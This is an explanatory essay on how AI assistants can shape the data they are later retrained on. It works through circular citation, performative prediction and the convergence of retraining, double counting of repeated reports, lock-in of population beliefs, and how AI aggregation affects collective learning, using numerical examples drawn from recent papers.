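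Sources that cite each other make the influence even harder to trace. Imagine a physiotherapist asks the assistant to write a page for her website, and the page says the medicine harms 10 patients in 1,000. A local newspaper quotes her. A patients' charity then puts the number in a leaflet and cites the newspaper. When the assistant's developers next collect text from the web, they find a health professional, a newspaper and a charity all giving the same figure. People wrote the newspaper article and the leaflet themselves, and both name a source. Someone checking the leaflet could trace the figure to the newspaper and then to the physiotherapist, but no further.

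This is *circular citation*, in which a claim returns to its origin attributed to other people. It can happen without any dishonesty if each person trusts the one before. It can also get around a common way of cleaning training data, which is to prefer reputable sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected ones, which include small-business and personal sites. A filter that kept only the well-connected sites would remove a lot of AI text, including the physiotherapist's page, but it might keep the newspaper article that quoted her. These estimates don't measure how often claims move from small sites to large ones.

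### Days or months

Text can return to an assistant in two ways, which differ greatly in speed. The faster is through web search, which many assistants use while answering a question. If the physiotherapist publishes her page on Monday and a search engine picks it up by Wednesday, the assistant could cite it on Thursday without any change to the model.

Retraining is slower, mainly because developers have to filter the text, train the new model and test it. A page may take months to affect an answer, even though the 71 archive snapshots that Visokay and colleagues used come out about every six weeks.

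The slower route is also harder to undo. An assistant that relies on a search result can link to it, and if the physiotherapist corrects her page, the next search may find the correction. After retraining, the claim is in the model's parameters, mixed with everything else it has learned, so correcting the page doesn't change the model. But a single search result can do damage on its own, because an answer may rest on two or three pages. A single page among the billions in a training set will usually matter much less unless other pages repeat it.

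An assistant that both searches the web and is trained on web text can increase the number of pages that repeat a claim. It finds the physiotherapist's page through search and repeats the figure to other users. Some of them write pages of their own, which later searches find. If each round takes a week and the developers retrain the model after six months, the claim can go through about 26 rounds before the new model is trained on any of the resulting pages.

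## What repeated learning from the returned data does to the system's belief

When developers retrain an assistant on beliefs it has shaped, the new version gives people new answers, and those answers shape the next round of data. As this repeats, an error in the first version could grow, persist or disappear. In the simplest case, the error disappears even if the assistant has a lot of influence, but this can take years.

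### A false answer that fades

Suppose people ask the assistant what percentage of the population carries a gene that makes the medicine riskier. Based only on their doctors and other independent sources, they would say 30 on average. The assistant believes the answer is 60, and says so. If the influence weight *w* is 0.9, the average belief becomes 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57. The developers survey the public and retrain the assistant on the answers, so it now believes and says 57. The public's average drops to 0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 30 = 54.3, and the next version of the assistant believes that. After ten rounds its belief is about 40.5.

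Each round applies the same rule to the system's belief *b*:

new *b* = *w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *s*.

Subtracting *s* from both sides gives

new *b* − *s* = *w* × (*b* − *s*),

so every round multiplies the gap between the system's belief and the independent evidence by *w*. The gap starts at 30 points, and how fast it closes depends heavily on the weight.

| Influence weight *w* | Belief after one round | Belief after ten rounds | Rounds needed to close 90% of the gap |
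|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 37.8 | 30.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 30.03 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 52.5 | 31.7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 40.5 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 230 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | never |

If the developers retrain every six months, 22 rounds take 11 years. But a weight of 0.9 is very high. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues implied a weight of about 0.26 straight after a conversation, which would remove most of the error within a year. The correction also depends on the assistant being sincere, so that its message falls as its belief falls.

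Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a more general version of this rule, in which

observed average = α × stable signal + β × deployed prediction.

The *stable signal* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The stable signal might be the video's quality. The prediction also matters, because the platform gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place, and people then watch them for longer. The gene example is not Hardt's, but it has the same form, with independent evidence as the stable signal, α = 1 − *w* and β = *w*. (Hardt also gives a way to estimate β from two successive retrainings.)

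### Why retraining settles down

The general theory starts from the distribution map, which takes a model with parameters θ to the data it would produce, *D*(θ). Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss, or penalty for error, on the data from the current model. A performatively stable model already has the lowest loss on its own data, so retraining leaves it unchanged. In the gene example, θ is the assistant's estimate, a single number, and *D*(θ) is the spread of survey answers people would give after hearing it. The only stable value is 30, because people who hear 30 say 30 on average.

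In 2020 Perdomo and co-authors proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if people's response is weak enough. "Weak enough" depends on three quantities, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out in their survey:

- *Sensitivity* (ε) limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Researchers measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the answers in one survey to turn it into the other. If the parameters change by some amount, the data move by at most ε times that amount.
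- *Smoothness* (*L* here) limits how much a change in the data can tilt the loss, meaning how much it changes the loss's slope at any given model.
- *Strong convexity* (γ) is the minimum curvature of the loss. Picture the loss as a valley with the best model at the bottom. Tilting a steep-sided valley hardly moves its lowest point, but tilting a nearly flat one can move it a long way.

Retraining converges if ε is less than γ ÷ *L*.

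Deploying two models a distance *d* apart produces data that differ by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *L*ε*d*. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the two retrained models are at most *L*ε*d* ÷ γ apart. If *L*ε ÷ γ is less than 1, retraining is a *contraction*, a map that reduces the distance between any two points to at most a fixed fraction of what it was. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, here the stable model, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. After *k* rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (*L*ε ÷ γ)*ᵏ* times the initial distance.

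For squared-error loss, *L* and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the gene example, raising the message by one point raises the average answer by *w* points, so ε equals *w*. The theorem therefore covers every influence weight below 1 and gives the same rate of convergence as the direct calculation.

Repeated learning can converge on a bad result. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the only stable model can be the worst one available when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Imagine a theatre that puts on 100 shows a year. Because of word of mouth, the audience at each show is 0.8 times the number of shows that year, so each show draws 80 people. Tickets cost $1, and the theatre's yearly costs in dollars are half the square of the number of shows, so it makes $8,000 − $5,000 = $3,000. But a manager who assumes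 the audience will stay at 80 will calculate that 80 shows would be most profitable. With 80 shows, there is less word of mouth and the audience falls to 64, so the manager cuts again. As this repeats, the theatre moves towards no shows and no profit.

The theatre case meets the conditions of the 2020 theorem, with a ratio *L*ε ÷ γ of 0.8, so retraining can reliably lead to the worst outcome even when those conditions hold. When sensitivity is low, the damage is limited because stable models must lie close to the best ones.

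Finding the best model is harder than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that developers can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produced, but to check whether it is the best, they would need to know what data every other model would have produced. Aiming for the best model also involves what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *steering*, or lowering a model's error by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Plain retraining doesn't aim to do this, although it may move people anyway.

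### When the error fades more slowly, or stays

As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the distribution map describes people as responding to each model as if it were the first one anybody had deployed. In the gene example, people therefore forget the assistant's last answer every round, go back to 30, and move from there towards the new message.

Suppose instead that people start each round from what they already believe. After the first round, the public's average is 57, and the assistant learns 57. In the second round it says 57 to people who already think 57 on average, so both stay there. With a weight of 0.5, both stay at 45. I find this the most worrying weakness in the reassuring calculation, because independent evidence can correct the assistant only if people keep going back to that evidence, and most people have little reason to look up a gene twice. Real populations are probably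 between these two cases, since some patients will hear about the gene again from a doctor.

Developers may also keep old data. Suppose the training set starts with one batch averaging 60, and each round adds a batch of the same size. After one round, the two batches average 60 and 57, so the assistant believes 58.5. After ten rounds it still believes about 54.4, compared with 40.5 if the developers had trained only on the newest survey. Hardt analyses the same process for language models trained on a growing pool of real and AI-generated text. If a tenth of each new batch is independent of the model, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to *t*^(−0.1), where *t* is the number of rounds, so halving the error requires increasing the total number of rounds about 1,000-fold.

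The influence weight may also change. If more people use the assistant every year, *w* rises and independent evidence makes up a smaller share of what comes back. Hardt shows that the error still disappears if the sum of these shares over all rounds grows without limit. This happens with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the assistant's belief approaches 30. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum stays finite, half the original error remains, and the belief approaches 45. So influence below 100% guarantees correction only if it doesn't approach 100% too quickly.

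Finally, the independent evidence can change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies data that shift partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons. A larger outside part makes it easier for retraining to converge, but outside changes can also move the stable model. Suppose new genetic studies lower the independent average by one point each round. The assistant's belief also falls, but in the long run it lags the average by 1 ÷ (1 − *w*) points, which is 2 points when *w* is 0.5 and 10 points when *w* is 0.9. An assistant with a lot of influence would therefore be slow to learn about new discoveries from the public, even if its original error had disappeared.

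### Responses that jump

The 2020 theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice". Institutions often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

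Suppose a hospital regularly tests patients' livers if its model predicts a risk of serious damage above 5 in 1,000, and testing reduces the actual rate from 8 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model predicts 8, the hospital tests and the rate falls to 1. The retrained model then predicts 1, so the hospital stops testing and the rate returns to 8. With repeated retraining, the predictions alternate between 8 and 1 forever. No prediction is stable, because any prediction above 5 leads to a rate of 1 and any other leads to a rate of 8. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss a similar example from the 2020 paper, in which the predictions alternate between 0 and 1.

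Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that, even without jumps, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard in general once the response is slightly too strong for the theorem. This makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. They also showed that a method relying on retraining may need exponentially many rounds.

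Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by allowing developers to choose at random among several models. They use a *no-regret* learner, one whose average loss over time ends up about as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among the models that such a learner has deployed is stable however people respond. At the hospital, a learner that adjusted its prediction in small steps would end up hovering around 5. The prediction would be above 5 in about three sevenths of rounds and at or below 5 in the rest, so the average rate of injury would also be about 5. The prediction would be correct on average, but it would not match the risk with testing or the risk without it, which is what a patient wants to know.

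A newer method needs far fewer deployments, which matters because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. However, the number of deployments still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the guarantee assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a single valley. Both limits make the method impractical for a language model with billions of parameters.

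### Influence stronger than the evidence

The gene example can't go wrong this way, because its response has no jumps and *w* can't be more than 1. Behaviour can respond more strongly. On Hardt's video platform, for example, raising a video's predicted watch time by one minute might lead people to watch it for two more minutes, which would make β equal to 2.

Suppose that people's watch time is the stable signal plus twice the prediction. The stable signal is 3 minutes for a documentary and 1 minute for a prank video, but the first model predicts 1 minute for the documentary and 5 for the prank. People then watch the documentary for 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 minutes and the prank for 1 + 2 × 5 = 11. If the model is retrained on these figures, the next watch times are 13 and 23 minutes. With each round of retraining, both predictions grow and so does the prank's lead, even though the documentary has the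 higher stable signal.

Hardt shows that *regularisation*, a penalty on large predictions, can stop this. With squared error, it simply divides each new prediction by a number that the developers choose, which must be larger than β. If they divide by 4, the predictions develop as follows:

| Retraining | Documentary | Prank |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.63 |
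| 3 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| Eventually | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The documentary overtakes the prank in the third round. The final predictions are half the stable signal, but their 3 to 1 ratio is correct. This is what Hardt means by recovering the *direction* of the stable signal. Viewed as an arrow, the list of predictions ends up pointing the right way but may have the wrong length.

Developers can also use *normalisation*, rescaling the list to a fixed length after each round. Hardt proves that this works for positive influence of any strength, unless the first list points exactly opposite to the stable signal. The error, measured by the tangent of half the angle between the list and the stable signal, is multiplied each round by at most β ÷ (α + β). If clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, that factor is 0.9, so the ranking will eventually reflect quality.

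This is a strong result for a platform that only has to rank videos. It is much less useful for a single belief, because an arrow with only one number can only point up or down. On a scale from 0 to 100, every positive answer points up, so 30 and 60 have the same direction.

Developers could measure beliefs as points above or below 50, so that 30 becomes −20 and 60 becomes +10. The direction then shows whether more than half the population carries the gene, but normalised retraining still fails with an influence weight of 0.9. It rescales the assistant's belief to +1 and the independent evidence to −1, so the next estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which it rescales to +1 again. The assistant never stops believing "more than half". This doesn't contradict Hardt's theorem, because the assistant started in exactly the opposite direction to the evidence. That would be extremely unlikely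 with thousands of questions, but it happens whenever the direction is wrong on a single question.

Regularised retraining gets the sign right, but the size of the answer depends on where the developers put zero. If they divide each new estimate by 1.1, the assistant ends up at 15 on the original scale. On the scale centred at 50, it ends up at −10, which corresponds to 40 on the original scale. Plain retraining would have reached the equivalent of 30 on the original scale in both cases. When *w* is below 1 and the developers want a number rather than just a sign, regularisation speeds up convergence but leads to the wrong answer.

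Hardt's result is more helpful for patterns across many questions, such as which of 50 medicines are the most dangerous. Even then, regularisation can get the ranking wrong if the assistant has more influence on some questions than on others. Suppose independent evidence puts the share of people with a risky gene at 30% for one medicine and 20% for another, and *w* is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If the developers again divide by 1.1, the assistant's belief ends up at 15% for the first medicine and about 16.7% for the second. The order reverses because the penalty lowers the estimate most where independent evidence has the least weight.

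### The signal that survives may be false

Mathematically, the stable signal is whatever the model doesn't affect, so it need not be the truth. In Hardt's example it is the quality of a video, but a misleading thumbnail that attracts viewers wherever the platform puts the video is also part of it.

In the gene example, the stable signal is what people would believe without the assistant. If the true share of carriers is 10%, retraining improves the assistant's answer from 60 to 30 and then stops. If the assistant instead said 60 because it had learned from good genetic studies, and 60 is correct, retraining on public opinion would still take it to 30, with each round replacing some knowledge with a popular mistake. With a weight of 0.9, the assistant would still be at 40.5 after ten rounds. Its influence is useful in this case because it slows the loss of a true belief.

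Old prejudices can return in the same way. The white unionists in Merton's account believed, long before AI systems existed, that Black workers were natural strikebreakers. Suppose an assistant began with Merton's explanation, that exclusion from the unions caused the strikebreaking. If its developers repeatedly retrained it on the unionists' beliefs, and the unionists kept returning to their old sources, the assistant would come to share the prejudice. Hardt's theorem would apply here, with the prejudice as the stable signal.

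How bad this is depends on what else the developers train on. Few developers would rely on opinion surveys for a medical fact when they could use clinical trials. Trials stay independent of the assistant as long as it hasn't affected how researchers run or report them, and they add a stable signal much closer to the truth. The danger is greatest for questions that nobody has studied properly, because public belief may be the only plentiful source.

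### Changing people and learning from them

Hardt's main calculations assume unlimited data, so the developers know the public's average exactly. Real developers have only a sample, and they want to know whether a model that fits the sample will also work for everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well they can judge this when people react to the model.

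An upper limit can be derived for a model's error, and it grows with the share of people in the sample who react to the model. In ordinary statistics, collecting more data shrinks the uncertainty towards zero. Here it does so only if the share of people who react also shrinks to zero. If 3% of users change their answers because of the assistant, surveying ten times as many users won't remove the part of the limit that comes from those changes. Repeated retraining can raise the limit further, and if people respond strongly enough, the limit rises exponentially with the number of rounds.

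Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. In the worst case, which they call an "empirical echo chamber", the people in the sample make the model's predictions come true while everyone else does the opposite. For example, developers might test an assistant's answer about the gene on loyal users, who accept it, and then release it to a suspicious public, who conclude that the real figure must be low. The results would be excellent in the trial and terrible after the release.

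The researchers used German employment records to see how large these limits are in practice. Job centres can use predictions to decide who gets training, which can help people find work and so change the outcome the model predicted. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816, or about 3%, had a change in their records within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by at most about 0.3, measured in log loss. A gap of 0.3 is large, since always predicting a 50% chance scores 0.69 on that scale. Ordinary sampling error contributed 0.01 of this, and the possible effect of the predictions contributed the other 0.29.

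In a partly simulated version, they assigned between 1% and 50% of a second group to training and assumed that everyone who got it found work. The limit on the error rose as more people received training. These figures are illustrative because the records don't include actual past predictions, and the limit can be far above the error itself. They show how much less a job centre can guarantee about its forecasts when it knows little about how people respond, not that job centres must choose between helping people and making good forecasts.

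Rodemann and colleagues find that the first model, trained before anyone has reacted, has the best guarantee and that later ones have weaker guarantees, which seems to conflict with Hardt's conclusion. In the gene example, the first model was the worst, and every round of retraining improved it. The results differ because Rodemann and colleagues assume that developers trained the first model on a random sample of people whom no model had influenced. An assistant trained that way would have started near 30, and retraining would have had nothing to correct. The assistant in the example started at 60 because of an error, so data that were even 10% independent could improve it.

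Rodemann and colleagues suggest using the first model for predictions and keeping the later samples to estimate how strongly people react. The assistant would keep basing its answer about the gene on a survey from before its release, and would use later surveys to find out how far it had changed the public's beliefs.

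## How agreement is mistaken for independent evidence

The retraining rule tracks what an assistant believes but leaves out how sure it is. A system that learns from people's reports normally becomes surer of a claim when more people make it, which is sensible if each person found the answer separately. If they got it from one another, or from the assistant, the system is *double counting*, treating a report as new evidence when it repeats evidence the system has already used.

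Two people are enough for agreement to be mistaken for independent evidence. Suppose that half of all new restaurants are good, and that a single meal gives the right impression 80% of the time. Anna tries a new restaurant and enjoys it, so the odds that it is good are 4 to 1, or 80%. She tells Ben, who has never been there, and a week later Ben tells her he has heard that the place is good. If Anna treats this as a second independent impression, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. After another such exchange she is at 64 to 1, or more than 98%. All of this evidence comes from her one meal, so the chance that she is wrong is still one in five, though she now puts it at one in 65.

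Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, call this *data incest*. In their version, the second diner does visit the restaurant, but the first diner's online rating influences his own. His rating adds some information, though less than one from someone who hadn't seen hers. They argue that a fair rating site would tell the first diner that her own rating had affected the one she is reading.

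### One observation, counted six times

Double counting can also lead people to the wrong answer when most of the evidence is right. Some pollsters ask people who they think will win an election, rather than whom they will vote for. The answers include what people have learned from their friends, so a small sample can stand in for a larger one. This often works well. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles cite a study of US presidential results in which the two questions pointed to different winners in 77 cases, and the question about who would win was right in 78% of them.

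They also show how it can fail. Six voters each have private evidence, 80% reliable, that candidate 1 is ahead. All six have also heard from the same friend, whose equally reliable evidence points to candidate 2. Each voter finds that the friend's evidence cancels out their own and tells the pollster that the race is 50–50. The pollster has her own evidence for candidate 2 and concludes that candidate 1 has only a 20% chance of being ahead.

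If she could count each piece of evidence once, she would have six for candidate 1 and two for candidate 2. The odds would be 4⁶ ÷ 4², or 256 to 1, in favour of candidate 1 (a probability of 99.6%), but the friend's single mistake has cancelled six correct observations.

The pollster can fix this by asking the friend as well. Without the friend's answer, the pollster can't tell whether six reports of "50–50" mean that the friend favoured candidate 2 and the voters' own evidence favoured candidate 1, or the reverse. An AI developer is in a better position than this pollster because the developer knows what the shared source told everyone.

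Krishnamurthy and Hoiles also looked for the pattern in an experiment with 36 students. In each of 1,658 trials, two students judged which of two grids of circles had the larger average diameter, and each saw the other's last answer before answering again. In 79% of trials, a student's answer could have influenced the partner's and then come back to the student as apparent support. In 21% of trials, this happened and at least one student also changed their mind. The experiment shows that the opportunity for double counting arises easily, even with two people and a simple task. But it didn't record what the students privately saw, so it can't show that double counting caused the changes.

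A survey about the medicine has the same structure as the poll, with the assistant in the friend's role. Suppose 1,000 people put the risk at 7 in 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 6.7 to 7.3. That interval is fine as an estimate of public opinion but far too narrow as an estimate of the medicine's risk, because half the weight in the average comes from a single message in which the assistant put the risk at 10 in 1,000. Asking 100,000 people would narrow the interval further, but it would still be centered around 7.

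Removing AI-written text from the data doesn't help with this. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that even commissioning fresh human data assumes there are still people AI has not influenced.

### When the model knows where a report came from

A language model might avoid double counting if told which reports were repeats. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented yes-or-no questions in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. Each prompt gave the starting probability, the past accuracy of every source, and a set of reports, each marked as either a new observation or a repeat of an earlier one. This was enough information to calculate the right answer exactly.

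The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on the correct probabilities for such questions. They then added eight repeats of old evidence, one after another, each quoting the model's own previous answer. The models should not have changed their answers, but the answers moved by an average of 1.0 and 1.1 units of log-odds, in one direction or the other. One unit is enough to raise 80% to 92%.

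In another test, two reports had the same author and the same conclusion, but the prompt described one as a copy and the other as a new observation. The models' responses to the two reports differed by only 3% and 7% as much as they should have, so the models made almost no use of the information about where the reports came from.

Huang and colleagues then added a different kind of training, which penalised a model for changing its answer when a prompt added only repeats, and for responding differently to the same new evidence depending on how many repeats came before it. The drift after eight repeats fell to about 0.1 units. The models also became much better at telling copies from new observations, so the drift did not fall simply because they ignored all reports. The differences between their responses to copies and to new observations were 78% and 77% as large as they should have been.

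So double counting comes partly from how models are trained, not only from missing information. But the experiment supplied labels that surveys and web pages usually lack, and it used synthetic questions and models much smaller than a leading assistant.

### How a population can get stuck on an early error

Over many people and many rounds, double counting can inflate a population's confidence and also stop it from learning. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a population that stops learning from new evidence even though the evidence keeps arriving. The paper defines *lock-in* as a state in which a population holds a belief so firmly that contrary evidence no longer shifts it.

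The model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same number. Each round works as follows:

1. *Measurement.* Everyone, including the AI, measures the number, with random errors that are right on average.
2. *Private belief.* Everyone averages their own measurements so far. The *precision* of this average, which is 1 divided by its variance, is proportional to the number of measurements.
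3. *Listening.* The AI hears what each person believed in the previous round, and each person hears what the AI believed. The people don't talk to each other.
4. *Trust.* Listeners multiply the precision of what they hear by a trust weight. A weight of 0 means ignoring it, and a weight of 1 means taking it at face value. The AI gives each person a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI a weight of λ₂.
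5. *Combined belief.* Everyone averages their private belief with what they have heard, in proportion to precision, and adds up the precisions. This combined belief is what others hear in the next round.

The last step is wrong because it adds up the precisions as if the sources were independent. The AI's belief already includes what each person told it, and each person's belief already includes what the AI told them.

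This example has 100 people, sets both trust weights to 0.2, and counts precision in units of one measurement. After the first round, everyone has a precision of 1. In the second, the AI has made two measurements and adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 from the people, for a total of 22. In the third, each person adds 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 from the AI. In the fourth, the AI hears this back from all 100 people and adds 0.2 × 4.4 × 100 = 88. The AI treats this 88 as new, although it is the AI's original 22 returned four times as large.

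In general, each round trip multiplies the old precision by (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. If this is less than 1, the echoes die away. If it is more than 1, they grow exponentially, while real evidence only grows by one measurement per person per round. The threshold is therefore

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1.

With *N* = 101, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it. The model's rules give the following values for the AI's precision, compared with the number of measurements actually made.

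| Rounds | Actual measurements | AI's precision, weights of 0.05 | AI's precision, weights of 0.1 | AI's precision, weights of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 68 | 280 | 12,206 |
| 20 | 2,020 | 148 | 1,110 | 12.6 million |
| 40 | 4,040 | 308 | 4,420 | 13 trillion |

With weights of 0.2, the AI is as confident after 20 rounds as if it had seen 12.6 million measurements, when there have been only 2,020. People respond to the AI's confidence, so by the tenth round 99% of each person's belief comes from the AI and 1% from their own ten measurements. New measurements then have little effect.

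Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the probability of reaching the truth is zero. The printed theorem refers to the average of a person's own measurements, which must be a slip, because that average approaches the truth whatever anyone else says. The proof in the appendix is about the combined belief, for which the result makes sense.

This claim is weaker than it sounds because it counts any error, however small, as false. Suppose the true number is 30 and a single measurement is typically off by 10. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the errors in the early rounds largely cancel out, and the population typically gets stuck less than one point from the truth. It would be far too confident, but its estimate would be accurate enough for most purposes.

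The danger is much greater if the early errors are shared, which Qiu and colleagues assume they aren't. Suppose instead that a misprinted leaflet makes everyone's first measurement 20 points too high, and all later measurements are right on average. Someone who relied only on their own measurements would be 2 points too high after ten rounds and 0.2 after 100. In the loop, about half of the final belief comes from the first round, so the population stays between 8 and 12 points too high forever.

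Nobody has measured these trust weights, so it is hard to say whether real populations are above the threshold. The AI applies the weight to each person separately, so even a weight of 0.1 adds up to 10 across 100 people. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust per person tends to fall as a group grows, and that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gave the whole crowd a combined weight of 1, the multiplier would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns without relying on people.

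### Evidence for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation and in records of real conversations. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on a topic taken from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority, which read the group's opinions and stated a view. The simulated people heard this view and updated their opinions. Another model rated each opinion from 0 to 1.

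On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one run, the agents were at first split over whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them were close to 0.9.

The hypothesis predicts the agreement, but the extremity of the opinions may come from the instructions. The researchers told the agents to take an "unambiguous stance" and not to call the issue complex, which makes it hard to stay in the middle. They also told the agents that the authority was an expert. More importantly, the agents never received any new evidence. The simulation therefore shows opinions converging, but doesn't test whether a population would resist evidence against the opinion it had converged on. Qiu and colleagues list this among their plans for future work.

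The real conversations come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, recorded over about a year. The researchers extracted concepts from users' messages, arranged them in a tree with related concepts on neighbouring branches, and measured diversity by how far apart the concepts were. They concentrated on morality, politics and religion, and looked for a fall in diversity over time and a sudden downward turn in the trend when a newer model replaced an older one. A turn at that moment would suggest that the new model contributed to it, since most other influences change gradually.

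Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three model switches with data, although some other measures of diversity gave unclear results for one switch. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually, allowing for differences in language, conversation length and other factors. All six estimates pointed to lower diversity after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not one of them (*p* = 0.07).

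Even a clear fall in diversity could have several explanations. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data, and people may use it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occur.

A loss of diversity also doesn't show that people have come to believe something false. WildChat records what people talk about, not what they think is true. And beliefs would become less diverse if everyone who took the medicine learned the correct risk, 2 in 1,000. The model remains a good account of how lock-in could happen, but the data don't show that it has happened.

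### An AI that averages a divided population

In the lock-in model, people talk only to the AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds conversations between people and examines whether an AI that collects everyone's beliefs and reports back a summary helps a population learn.

Everyone gets one piece of evidence at the start and none afterwards. From then on, people repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to. This is the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread through a network. The AI adds two rules:

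new AI output = *r* × old AI output + (1 − *r*) × average of people's beliefs,

new personal belief = (1 − *c*) × average of neighbours' beliefs + *c* × AI output.

Here *c* is how much a person relies on the AI, and *r* is how much of its old output the AI keeps, so a low *r* means fast updating. The average in the first rule can give some groups more weight than others, for example because they write more online. In the end everyone reaches the same belief, a weighted average of the original evidence. The best possible result would weight each person's evidence equally. The *learning gap* is the distance between that result and the belief people actually reach.

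Even without AI, the estimate a group settles on usually differs from the best estimate based on its original evidence. Suppose a town of 200 people and another of 100 are estimating what share of people carry a gene. Their original evidence averages 20% in the larger town and 50% in the smaller one, so the best estimate is 30%. Any two people are eight times as likely to be in contact if they live in the same town. People in the larger town therefore give 94% of their attention to their own town, compared with 80% in the smaller one. The larger town's evidence ends up with 77% of the weight instead of the 67% it should have, and everyone settles on 26.8%.

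The next case adds an AI that weights the towns by population. The table shows the belief everyone eventually reaches if the AI replaces 90% of its output each round, and if it replaces only 1%. The figures use the consensus formula derived by Acemoglu and colleagues.

| Reliance on the AI | Fast updating (90%) | Slow updating (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in both towns | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| 5% in the larger town, 90% in the smaller | 24.9 | 29.6 |
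| 90% in the larger town, 5% in the smaller | 33.2 | 30.1 |

The slow AI brings people close to 30 in every case. The fast one helps in the first case and does harm in the second. In the third, it leaves people about as far off as they would be with no AI, but in the other direction. A developer who knew exactly who relied on the AI could adjust the training weights accordingly, but in practice nobody knows this precisely, and it can change.

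Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that reduce the learning gap for every pattern of reliance and across a wide range of degrees of segregation. They prove that a range of weights meets this requirement if the AI updates more slowly than a critical speed, and that essentially none do if it updates faster. The requirement is demanding, and an AI that updates too fast to meet it may still be useful in many actual populations.

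Slowness helps because the AI's first output summarises what people believed before they had influenced each other. A slow AI keeps repeating that summary, which reminds people of evidence they would otherwise have lost in conversation. A fast AI soon replaces it with beliefs that already reflect the larger town's dominance and the AI's own earlier influence, and passes these on as a summary of the evidence.

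But an AI that updates slowly preserves whatever it starts with. In this model, the AI bases its first output on people's beliefs, so that output is a good one. An assistant that started with a training error of 60% would preserve that error, and slow updating would pull both towns towards it.

Changing the training weights also has its limits. The learning gap always grows if the AI gives too much weight to a group that already dominates the conversation. In a population divided two to one, too much means more than 80% of the weight. Favouring the smaller group can help, but only if the population is moderately segregated, because there is not much to correct when segregation is low, and the smaller group's evidence gets too much influence when it is high.

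### Why local systems can do better

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single AI with several specialised systems, which could be AIs or older institutions such as local newspapers. In this version there are two questions, and each town has first-hand evidence about only one of them. Each specialised system covers one question and learns about it only from the town that has evidence on it. People in that town also rely on the system more than outsiders do.

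Suppose only the smaller town has evidence about the second question, and people in the larger town start out believing the answer is zero. With the same network as before and no AI, the two towns settle on 23% of the correct value. If reliance is 10% in the larger town and 20% in the smaller one, a fast global AI that weights the towns by population raises this only to 24%. A local AI with the same speed and reliance, but trained only on the smaller town, raises it to 50%.

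More generally, the theorems show that local systems reduce the learning gap on both questions compared with no system, and that replacing them with a global one always widens the gap on at least one question. This is because the global AI uses the same training weights for every question, but it would do better on the first with more weight on the larger town and on the second with more weight on the smaller one.

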